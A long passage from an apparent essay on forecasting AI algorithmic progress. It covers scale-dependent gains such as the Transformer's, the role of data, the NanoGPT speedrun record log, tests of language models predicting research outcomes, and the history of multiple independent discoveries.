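The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, since the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations used by the largest Transformer tested. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the fitted loss fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of inventions is much more secure than the 3,360× estimate of the total gain.

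The exponents could be wrong because hardly anyone has studied how to scale an LSTM, whereas the field spent years finding good settings for Transformers. Tuning has nearly closed a gap like this before. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until they found better settings for it. Tuning could easily shrink the factor of 352, but I would be surprised if it erased the gap.

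The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Some of that gap may come from better data and a long tail of other inventions, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. One critic said the field had produced more than 40 innovations, while the ablations covered only a handful, and listed over a dozen untested ones from recent open models by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Gundlach replied that most of these came after 2023, when the study period ended. That is a fair answer, but it means the 88 percent figure doesn't describe progress since then.

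A small experiment may be enough to find an advance that works best at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* stresses that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best with a lot of compute. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the three largest advances the paper identifies all began at tiny scale. Both points fit the Transformer, which already beat the LSTM by 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ operations. A small experiment could have shown that the Transformer was better, but not that it would one day be hundreds of times better.

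### One old discovery that looks like steady progress

The training compute (C) of notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, it rises by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6×, every year without any new inventions. This is where the 63 percent a year of Gundlach and colleagues' imaginary company comes from. A chart with the LSTM as its baseline would show a smooth exponential, which a reader could easily mistake for a steady flow of new ideas.

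So the measured rate of progress may reflect spending more than researchers' work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms is perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would bring in hardware. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 8-month estimate, largely agrees, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes.

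The original method is partly defensible because, after 2018, Ho and colleagues' data include models from different years with similar compute. If the later models were no better, the regression should find no progress. But compute and year were too closely correlated for this to work well.

Davidson argues that the distortion is small in the figures that AI companies use internally. A company probably compares its methods with those it used a few months earlier. Both sets include the Transformer, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Only methods found in between can gain from the growth in compute, which is small over a few months. At 4.1× a year, compute budgets grow by 1.4× in a quarter, which would increase the advantage of even a Transformer-like invention by only about 12 percent. A thousandfold increase in compute would multiply that advantage almost tenfold.

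This is convincing if companies do measure progress that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do and asks them to publish the data. The argument doesn't apply to public estimates that span a decade of models from many developers. Frequent measurement also doesn't make progress less lumpy, because a company that measured every quarter would still have seen a jump when it adopted the Transformer.

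### Mixture-of-experts may be another large step

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies of newer designs with many small experts, which report much larger gains. One reports 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Both find that the gain grows with compute, although their figures can't both be right for the same design, since a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ operations would have to be even larger at 10²².

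Replacing 2× with 7× in the reconstruction raises the total to about 11,800×. The Transformer's share falls from 72 to about 63 percent, while the share of all scale-dependent changes rises from 88 to 97 percent. Progress then comes from three large steps instead of two, and the small improvements contribute even less.

### Data and the rest of the gains

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts improvements into five categories and attaches rough sizes where possible.

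| Category | Examples | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser | The Transformer, then probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer inputs | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | FlashAttention, low-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, text from larger models | Important, but no overall figure |
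| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Human feedback, reinforcement learning, image input | No figure |

Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model it trains matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training the nanochat model costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from fitting software to hardware and 8× from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the reduction is 100×, or about 1.9× a year.

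No single factor dominates this breakdown, which seems to favour Hanson's view. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison starts just after the largest step. Byrnes also chose the four numbers so that their product would be 600, and he admits he has no experience training language models. The check therefore shows little more than that the account is possible.

Byrnes is sceptical of Amodei's guess of 4× a year for similar reasons. In the essay where he makes the guess, Amodei describes the discoveries at leading companies as often worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and once in a while 10×. Because these gains multiply, one 10× discovery equals nearly 13 of the 1.2× kind, so a company could make small discoveries constantly and still get much of its progress from a few large ones. Byrnes suspects that some of the small ones involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips,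 its use of each chip's capacity falls from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers have done real work, but anyone who counts it as a 1.5× gain in algorithms and also counts all the new chips has counted the same improvement twice.

Data may be the largest omission from the reconstruction. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic math and code. Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Measuring loss on ordinary web text can therefore miss much of what better data adds.

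Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

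The separate gains multiply to 44×, but the combined yearly rate of 1.57× compounds to only about 15× over six years. So the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap, as the Transformer's parts do. Patel and Han use a different measure. They call the two kinds mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores.

They acknowledge two serious caveats. Small models have little room for bad text, so they gain more from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with a bigger and messier collection. Many recipe improvements also make very large training runs possible, which experiments with small models can't show. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026), Hans Gundlach further objects that GPT-2's makers wasted compute by going over a small collection many times, so a larger collection would have helped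 them even if its text had been no better. He estimates that better text alone, with the amount of data held fixed, gives a gain of around 2× to 4×.

If data did drive most recent progress, that progress probably came in smaller steps than the reconstruction implies, since no single dataset had an effect as large as the Transformer's. But progress from data may not continue. Patel and Han point out that most of these datasets are selected from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from choosing better from a fixed stock are limited.

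### A small history with every step on record

Most of this evidence was reconstructed afterwards, but one small competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, has recorded its progress as it happened. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) documents the speedrun, in which contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the data. The competition started from Karpathy's May 2024 run, which took 45 minutes to train a model with 124 million parameters. By January 2025, 20 improvements had cut the record to 2.93 minutes.

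The table gives the five largest of those 20 steps, followed by a much later one.

| Date | Main change | Time before and after | Speed-up | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 min | 1.43× | Jordan |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 1.26× | Jordan, Bernstein |
| October 2024 | Several changes to the architecture | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 1.47× | Grad62304977, Jordan |
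| November 2024 | Extra skip connections and other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 min | 1.32× | Grad62304977, Jordan |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 1.43× | KoszarskyB |
| October 2026 | N-gram hints | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 6.0× | Brunborg |

The five early steps account for 59 percent of the combined gain from the first 20 steps, measured in logarithms, and the largest accounts for 14 percent. The gains are uneven, but the largest share is far below the Transformer's 72 percent. Credit was more concentrated at first. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, is listed in the log on all of the first nine improvements and none of the next eleven.

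By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified every record and found that ideas it judged shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new software library or tuning a setting, contributed a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas the remaining factor of about 1.5. Grouped by origin, imported methods contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted methods 3.0 and new inventions only 1.6. METR made these judgements with an AI model's help, and the log omits contestants' failed attempts.

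A step's size in the competition is a poor guide to its value elsewhere. Muon cut training time by only a fifth when it first appeared, but developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Other tricks may help only models as small as those in the competition. Jordan and colleagues' October 2024 version trained 3.75 times faster than its baseline, but when they scaled it up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2's largest model on one benchmark at only 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version.

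Small steps also came at an uneven pace. The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20 percent in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The steps had become tiny. Of the 29 improvements that took the record from 214 to 132 seconds, 25 cut the time by less than 3 percent.

Then Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in one step, a larger gain than all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. This step accounts for 30 percent of all progress in the competition since May 2024. The method retrieves hints for the model based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. It may help large models much less, since they can memorise common phrases themselves.

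A forecaster who had fitted an exponential distribution to the sizes of the first 20 steps would have given each new record about a one in 500,000 chance of being that large. The forecaster would have been wrong to assume that steps far larger than any in the sample were extremely rare, because 20 small steps aren't enough evidence for that.

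## Can the location and form of the next improvement be foreseen?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries, even in principle. The argument appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to foresee the course of history. naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, outlines it in three steps:

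1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first step, and Mises Wire treats the second as the key one. Popper defended the second step by imagining a predictor, which could be a scientist, a research community or a computer. If the predictor could work out today exactly what it will discover next year, it would already know the result. It would then have nothing left to discover, so its prediction would be wrong.

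Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub. The forecaster has invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years as predicted.

### What the argument leaves open

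MacIntyre's argument works only if the forecast has to describe the invention. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without having the idea of a wheel, that someone would soon find a way to move heavy loads with half the effort, or that the improvement would come from putting something under the load rather than from stronger ropes. Of the six things a forecast of algorithmic progress can target, the argument rules out predicting only the form of a new idea, and only in full detail. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

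People have tried to forecast the arrival of AI without saying how it would work. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, extrapolated the falling cost of computing, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tries to forecast the discovery of an algorithm without knowing what it looks like. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with a search that can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used at most about 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that the search they need could end at any point between those numbers, with an equal chance for each factor of ten. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 remaining factors of ten, for a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true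 chance is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The equal chances are arbitrary, and other assumptions would give very different answers.

Popper's argument also applies only to predicting one's own discoveries, so it doesn't rule out that a company's staff could foresee what will later surprise outsiders.

In AI research, describing a method is often the easy part. Researchers described mixture-of-experts networks in 1991, about thirty years before they became common in large language models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, borrowed methods contributed far more than new ones. If most improvements come from ideas that somebody has already written down, a forecaster mainly needs to know which of them will work, and MacIntyre's argument does not rule that out.

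### Why a good method can look useless

Testing a method properly can be very expensive. A forecaster who dismisses everything that fails at small scale will miss some improvements that work only at larger scale, but nobody can afford to retest every failure at full size.

A change can also help one model and hurt another of about the same size. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example with the Muon optimiser. A statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted that one variant of Muon would improve a small model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte of text, because such variants had usually helped in other training setups. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon. A language model that read a description of the setup, without any past results, predicted that Nanochat would get worse by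 0.035.

The outcome of a training run can be hard to predict even when the run is partly complete. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real runs and showed forecasters the first 20 percent of each, along with its settings and code. They scored the forecasts from 0, for repeating the last value, to 1, for a perfect prediction. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail, so a developer could spend a fifth of the budget and still not know whether to continue.

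Past trials can guide a forecaster only to the extent that the results of different methods are related. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares research to a search for the lowest point in an unknown landscape. If every point has a random height, a researcher can only keep trying new ones. If nearby points have similar heights, past trials help predict the height of points close to those already tried, but not of distant ones. If the whole landscape follows a hidden pattern, someone who understands the pattern can predict the height of points that nobody has tried. Scaling laws show that such a pattern exists when developers enlarge a model without changing its design, but it is much less clear whether one connects different designs.

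### Forecasts of direction, and what happened

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the forecast *The future of deep learning* on the Keras Blog in May 2017. It is unusually easy to score because it describes mechanisms as well as topics.

| Chollet's forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will contain programming elements such as loops and branches alongside learned pattern recognition | Mostly wrong about the models' insides, but models do write programs and run them as tools |
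| Training will need more than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each parameter | Wrong so far: leading models still depend on it |
| Software will find architectures automatically, so engineers won't design them by hand | Partly right: AI agents now run many of the experiments |
| Developers will reuse trained models widely, along with a shared library of program modules | Right about reusing models, wrong about the library |

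Chollet was right to expect new interest in programs that write programs. But he thought that neural networks with built-in algorithmic parts would be far more practical than generating source code directly. Instead, generating source code proved more practical and became one of the main uses of language models. The essay doesn't mention attention, the central operation of the Transformer, which Google researchers published only a month later. It also doesn't suggest making models much larger. Chollet called the essay completely speculative, so these misses are weak evidence about his judgement. But they show that an expert can choose promising topics and still miss the most important change.

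Erdil argues that readers of *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, made a different mistake by expecting future AI to be a better version of the systems of the time. The book presented recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This described those systems well, since they mostly learned from labelled examples to classify images or estimate risks. Similarly, a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025.

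The book was right about the mechanism, since language models are pretrained to predict the next token. But knowing that AI would be good at prediction didn't help anyone foresee that training a program to predict text would enable it to write software. Erdil is probably too skeptical of extrapolation in general, though he accepts that it works for tasks AI can already do a little.

Price and colleagues published their projections for RAND more recently, in April 2025, so any judgment of them is provisional. They identified two channels for improvement: better data and an architecture that learns more efficiently than the Transformer. Better data was a good choice, as synthetic data became a major use of computing power at leading companies. Architecture has brought less improvement. Developers have made attention more efficient and used more mixture-of-experts designs, but no publicly described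 architecture has replaced the Transformer in leading models.

Their expectation that small models would dominate unless both channels succeeded has been less accurate. The most capable models of 2026 were still large and expensive to train, although the architecture channel had succeeded only in part. One reason may be reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which fits neither channel well and had already produced the first reasoning models in 2024. The projections are also hard to disprove because they include no probabilities or dates. Most innovations in pretraining involve either data or architecture, so naming both was fairly safe.

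In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left to found Safe Superintelligence, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said AI was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

If Sutskever's forecast meant that pretraining would bring little further improvement, it looks wrong, because METR dates the start of OpenAI's steep fall in loss to about three months later. If it meant that methods would matter more than raw computing power, it looks more accurate, and Anthropic's Kaplan now holds a similar view. Sutskever also expected progress to require a better understanding of why models generalise so much worse than people, and it is still unclear in 2026 whether he was right. Because the forecast can be read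 in three ways, each with a different verdict, it is not much use to someone deciding where to invest.

Forecasts that scaling would keep working did much better. Sutskever made an early one in 2014, when he told a conference that anyone who trained a very big neural network on a big enough dataset was guaranteed to succeed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly with scale, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude, and concluded that larger models would continue to perform better. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, came out that year and fitted the forecast. GPT-4 followed in 2023.

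This forecast succeeded despite considerable scepticism, and it came from people who held a definite view about direction. It was also an easier kind of forecast than Chollet's because it required no new invention. Researchers had measured a curve and predicted that it would continue. They were still wrong about how to divide compute between parameters and text, which was an important detail.

### Predicting what researchers will study

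Several groups have tested how often people or programs predict the right direction, using thousands of cases. A handful of famous forecasts can't show this, especially since people remember the striking ones.

*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) turned 143,000 AI papers into a network of about 64,000 concepts, linking two concepts if they had appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. It then compared ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs would gain a link within one, three or five years. The measure was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair that gained a link above a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods reached 0.93. For pairs that would appear together in at least three papers, they exceeded 0.995.

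Even with numbers this high, a forecaster would raise many false alarms, because only 1 to 3 percent of the pairs gained a link. Suppose that 2 percent do, that the AUC is 0.93, and that the scores of pairs with and without a new link follow bell curves of equal width. To catch half of the future links, the forecaster would have to accept nearly two false alarms for each correct prediction. Links are also a weak sign of progress, because a link shows that someone wrote about two ideas together, whether or not the combination worked. Some links are also easy to predict. "Neural network" was the most connected concept, and anyone could guess that it would soon appear beside many new terms.

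Forecasting new topics is harder. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, including one by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed their selection criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they selected, 27 percent emerged, compared with 13.5 percent of all candidates. Their selections included 63 percent of all the candidates that emerged. Doubling the success rate would be valuable to a research funder with many small grants to give, but most of the selected topics still failed to emerge.

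The popularity of existing topics is also hard to forecast. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted about 98,000 AI papers into 202 topics and predicted how each topic's share of papers would change from one year to the next. The best simple method, which used the past records of the authors working on each topic, explained 17 percent of the variation between topics. Extending each topic's trend in a straight line explained 15 percent. These methods were meant only as a starting point, so more sophisticated ones might do better.

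Vague forecasts can easily look successful. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models recent papers on a topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over the following months. Another model judged whether any later paper matched. Given a short summary of past papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one match among its five ideas in 76 percent of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had one in 95 percent. The smaller model probably did not understand the future of AI better. A separate assessment of 832 forecasts found that its ideas were broader, although it kept its lead under a stricter matching rule for several of the prompting methods. RAND's two channels are also broad, which makes it easier for later work to match them.

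### Choosing between ideas

A research manager may care more about which of several proposals will work than about what other people will study. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published experiments and had a language model predict, without seeing the results, which idea had done better on most of the original paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that searched earlier papers. It chose correctly for 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs.

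Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 expert researchers, who worked in groups of five on 45 difficult pairs. The groups' majority votes were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the trained model was right 64.4 percent of the time. The difference is 7 pairs, so the size of the model's lead is very uncertain. The best expert on each topic reached 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts afterwards from the same answers, which inflates that figure. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, whereas in practice they would have weeks to think about a project and perhaps results from a small trial.

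Published papers could have contained hints about the right answer, since researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than the old one. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found only slight biases. They also tested the model on 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines, and it got 63.6 percent right. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

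*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results from a much smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on past comparisons chose the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. But in the main test, the training and test ideas came from the same years. The result shows that a model can learn which kinds of method tend to perform better, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict which future ideas will succeed.

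Newer models can predict experimental results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to programs for past machine-learning competitions would affect the programs' scores. AI models had proposed the changes, half of them intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, predicted the direction correctly 82 percent of the time, and its predictions explained 49 percent of the variation in the size of the effects. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a developer who tried only the idea that Claude ranked highest in a large set would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea.

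They criticise the models for underestimating large changes. When the true change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who explained the same 49 percent of the variation would have predicted only about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's prediction was slightly too extreme. Even well-calibrated forecasts will therefore rarely single out an extreme success, such as the next Transformer, in advance.

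Models predict how untested changes will rank much more accurately when they can read records of past experiments. Wang and colleagues gathered 2,653 experiments that used about 172,000 hours of chip time, and measured how well a model's predicted ranking matched the true one, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across five kinds of research, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read results from the same setup. Results from other setups also raised the average, from 0.63 to 0.73, in a separate test on pretraining. In one setup, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them.

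In Cunningham's terms, this part of AI research has a pattern that extends beyond the nearest trials. A company with years of private logs can therefore probably predict its next improvement better than outsiders can, even if both use the same AI model. However, the pretraining experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so they can't show whether the records would help predict a change that improves results only at large scale.

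*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran a similar test with 1,173 experiments that people and AI models had proposed while working on four research tasks. The forecaster saw the earlier experiments in each series and predicted the next score. Predicting no change from the last score gives a baseline error, and random variation between repeated runs sets the minimum error. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by October 2030.

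### Producing the idea

All of these tests supply the ideas, but a forecaster who wants to know the form of the next improvement has to come up with one. Models do much worse at this. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared both tasks on recent advances from eight scientific disciplines. GPT-5.4 chose the correct mechanism from four options 79 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. When it had to propose an approach, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the scientists had done. The models' proposals scored higher for feasibility, between 4.8 and 6.0, so they often suggested something that could work, even though it was seldom what the scientists tried.

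Wu and colleagues also asked models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 49 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. It did hardly better on events from before the end of its training data, so the questions may test small details of wording more than knowledge of the future. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. Some of this error is inevitable, because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026 and leaves out any that were delayed past then.

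Models can get closer when given strong hints. In a second test, Ajith and colleagues gave them the titles and abstracts of the most influential references in a future AI paper, and asked them to write the paper's title and abstract. On a scale from 1 to 10, a random paper from the same field scored 1.3 for similarity to the real one, and one of the references scored 4.3. GPT-5's attempts scored 5.6, or 5.9 when it could search the earlier literature, so it improved modestly on the references. A real forecaster wouldn't have the list of references, and choosing the right few papers to combine may be most of the difficulty.

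*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports several cases in which models, without searching the literature, proposed ideas very similar to those in papers from the previous three months. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing each token with the previous two or three before every attention step, much like a published design called the canon layer. These cases show that a model can sometimes reach an idea at about the same time as human researchers. But a model that makes enough proposals will match a few papers by luck, and the paper does not report how many proposals matched nothing.

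None of this amounts to inventing a new kind of component. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions that AI models had submitted to their research tasks. They counted a solution as invented only if some structural part of it didn't exist in the literature. None of the solutions qualified, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 72 percent combined known components, 20 percent tuned a standard recipe, and 8 percent modified a component. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one chip, which gave little reason to risk trying an unusual idea. The results therefore can't show that AI models are worse than people at invention, but they do show that good research results often don't require it, which makes forecasting easier.

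### From loss to abilities

Even if forecasters correctly predict a new method and how far it will lower the loss, they still have to work out what the resulting model will be able to do. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on another test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a simple extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

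One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, while an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a difficult step in an argument, and a new model gives the right step a probability of 99 percent instead of 50. The average loss falls by about 0.00007, too little to see on OpenAI's chart. But in a proof with 50 such steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from about one in a quadrillion to 60 percent. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore have very different abilities, even before post-training widens the gap.

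Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart, which Mowshowitz quotes, seems right, since no prediction linking abilities to levels of loss is known. But it wasn't a fair test for outsiders, who had no measurements to work from. OpenAI's researchers could have written down what they expected from a model at a loss of 0.80 or 0.76, but if they did, they haven't published it.

The next test can be fairer, because anyone can now list the tasks they expect a model to complete when its loss reaches 0.70, which OpenAI may achieve by late 2027 even on the slower projection. A useful list would give a probability for each task and include tasks that current models always fail, because predicting slightly better scores on familiar tests is much easier.

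## Would someone else have found it?

When several teams are close to the same result, a forecaster can expect it soon without knowing which team will get there first. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that inventions usually come about this way. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Standard examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance.

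### The case for inevitability

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". Some of his evidence came from the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made independently. If Merton was right, a discovery that only one person made is the exception that needs explaining. Often the explanation may be that everyone else heard about the discovery and stopped looking.

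*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable array of less talented scientists. In his view, others would eventually have found everything the genius found, but it would have taken many of them. Merton also thought that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had worked out. Histories seldom record the people who tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within, say, ten years. A funder who cuts the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplicated work may make the discovery no longer inevitable.

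Chance alone will also produce some duplicate discoveries. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 37 percent of the apples have nobody reaching for them, 37 percent have one person, and 26 percent have two or more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea into a model in which many people each have a small chance of making any given discovery. He ran simulations with several assumptions about how scientists share news and how hard problems are. The simulations produced the same pattern of double and triple discoveries but different numbers of results that nobody would find, so we can't work out from a list of duplicates how much science has missed.

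### What counts as the same discovery

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) checked about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person had worked on or plausibly described 105 of them, and 72 (38 percent) had more than one success or near-success. The difference between these counts matters because people can describe an invention before anyone can build it. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time would almost certainly not have let anyone build it. His patent is good evidence that someone else would have had the idea, but weak evidence that someone else would have made it work.

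The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had a similar objection about the discovery of energy conservation. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014), Kuhn thought the supposed co-discoverers had found different pieces of a theory that only later came together. Mathematics offers clearer cases because theorems are easier to compare. In 1971, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow found roughly equivalent versions of a founding theorem of computational complexity.

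Loose matching can greatly inflate the count of simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classifies 64 of 80 hand-checked papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That leaves 34 with an independent counterpart, which lowers the rate from 80 to 43 percent.

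Another problem is that seemingly independent inventors may have shared information. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently started after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Historians often disagree about such cases. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys in which almost all important technologies had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) disputes Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others.

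A discovery can be inevitable for people with a certain training and still be out of reach for others who are just as able. Even people who never meet may read the same journals, and when they don't, their work becomes less alike. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year of the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

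The lists also leave out ideas that nobody else found, so they can't be used to calculate how often ideas are found more than once. Clancy collects estimates that avoid this problem. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5 percent over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results confidentially before publication, the structures of 2.9 percent of proteins had been worked out by more than one team. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of finding an abandoned idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years.

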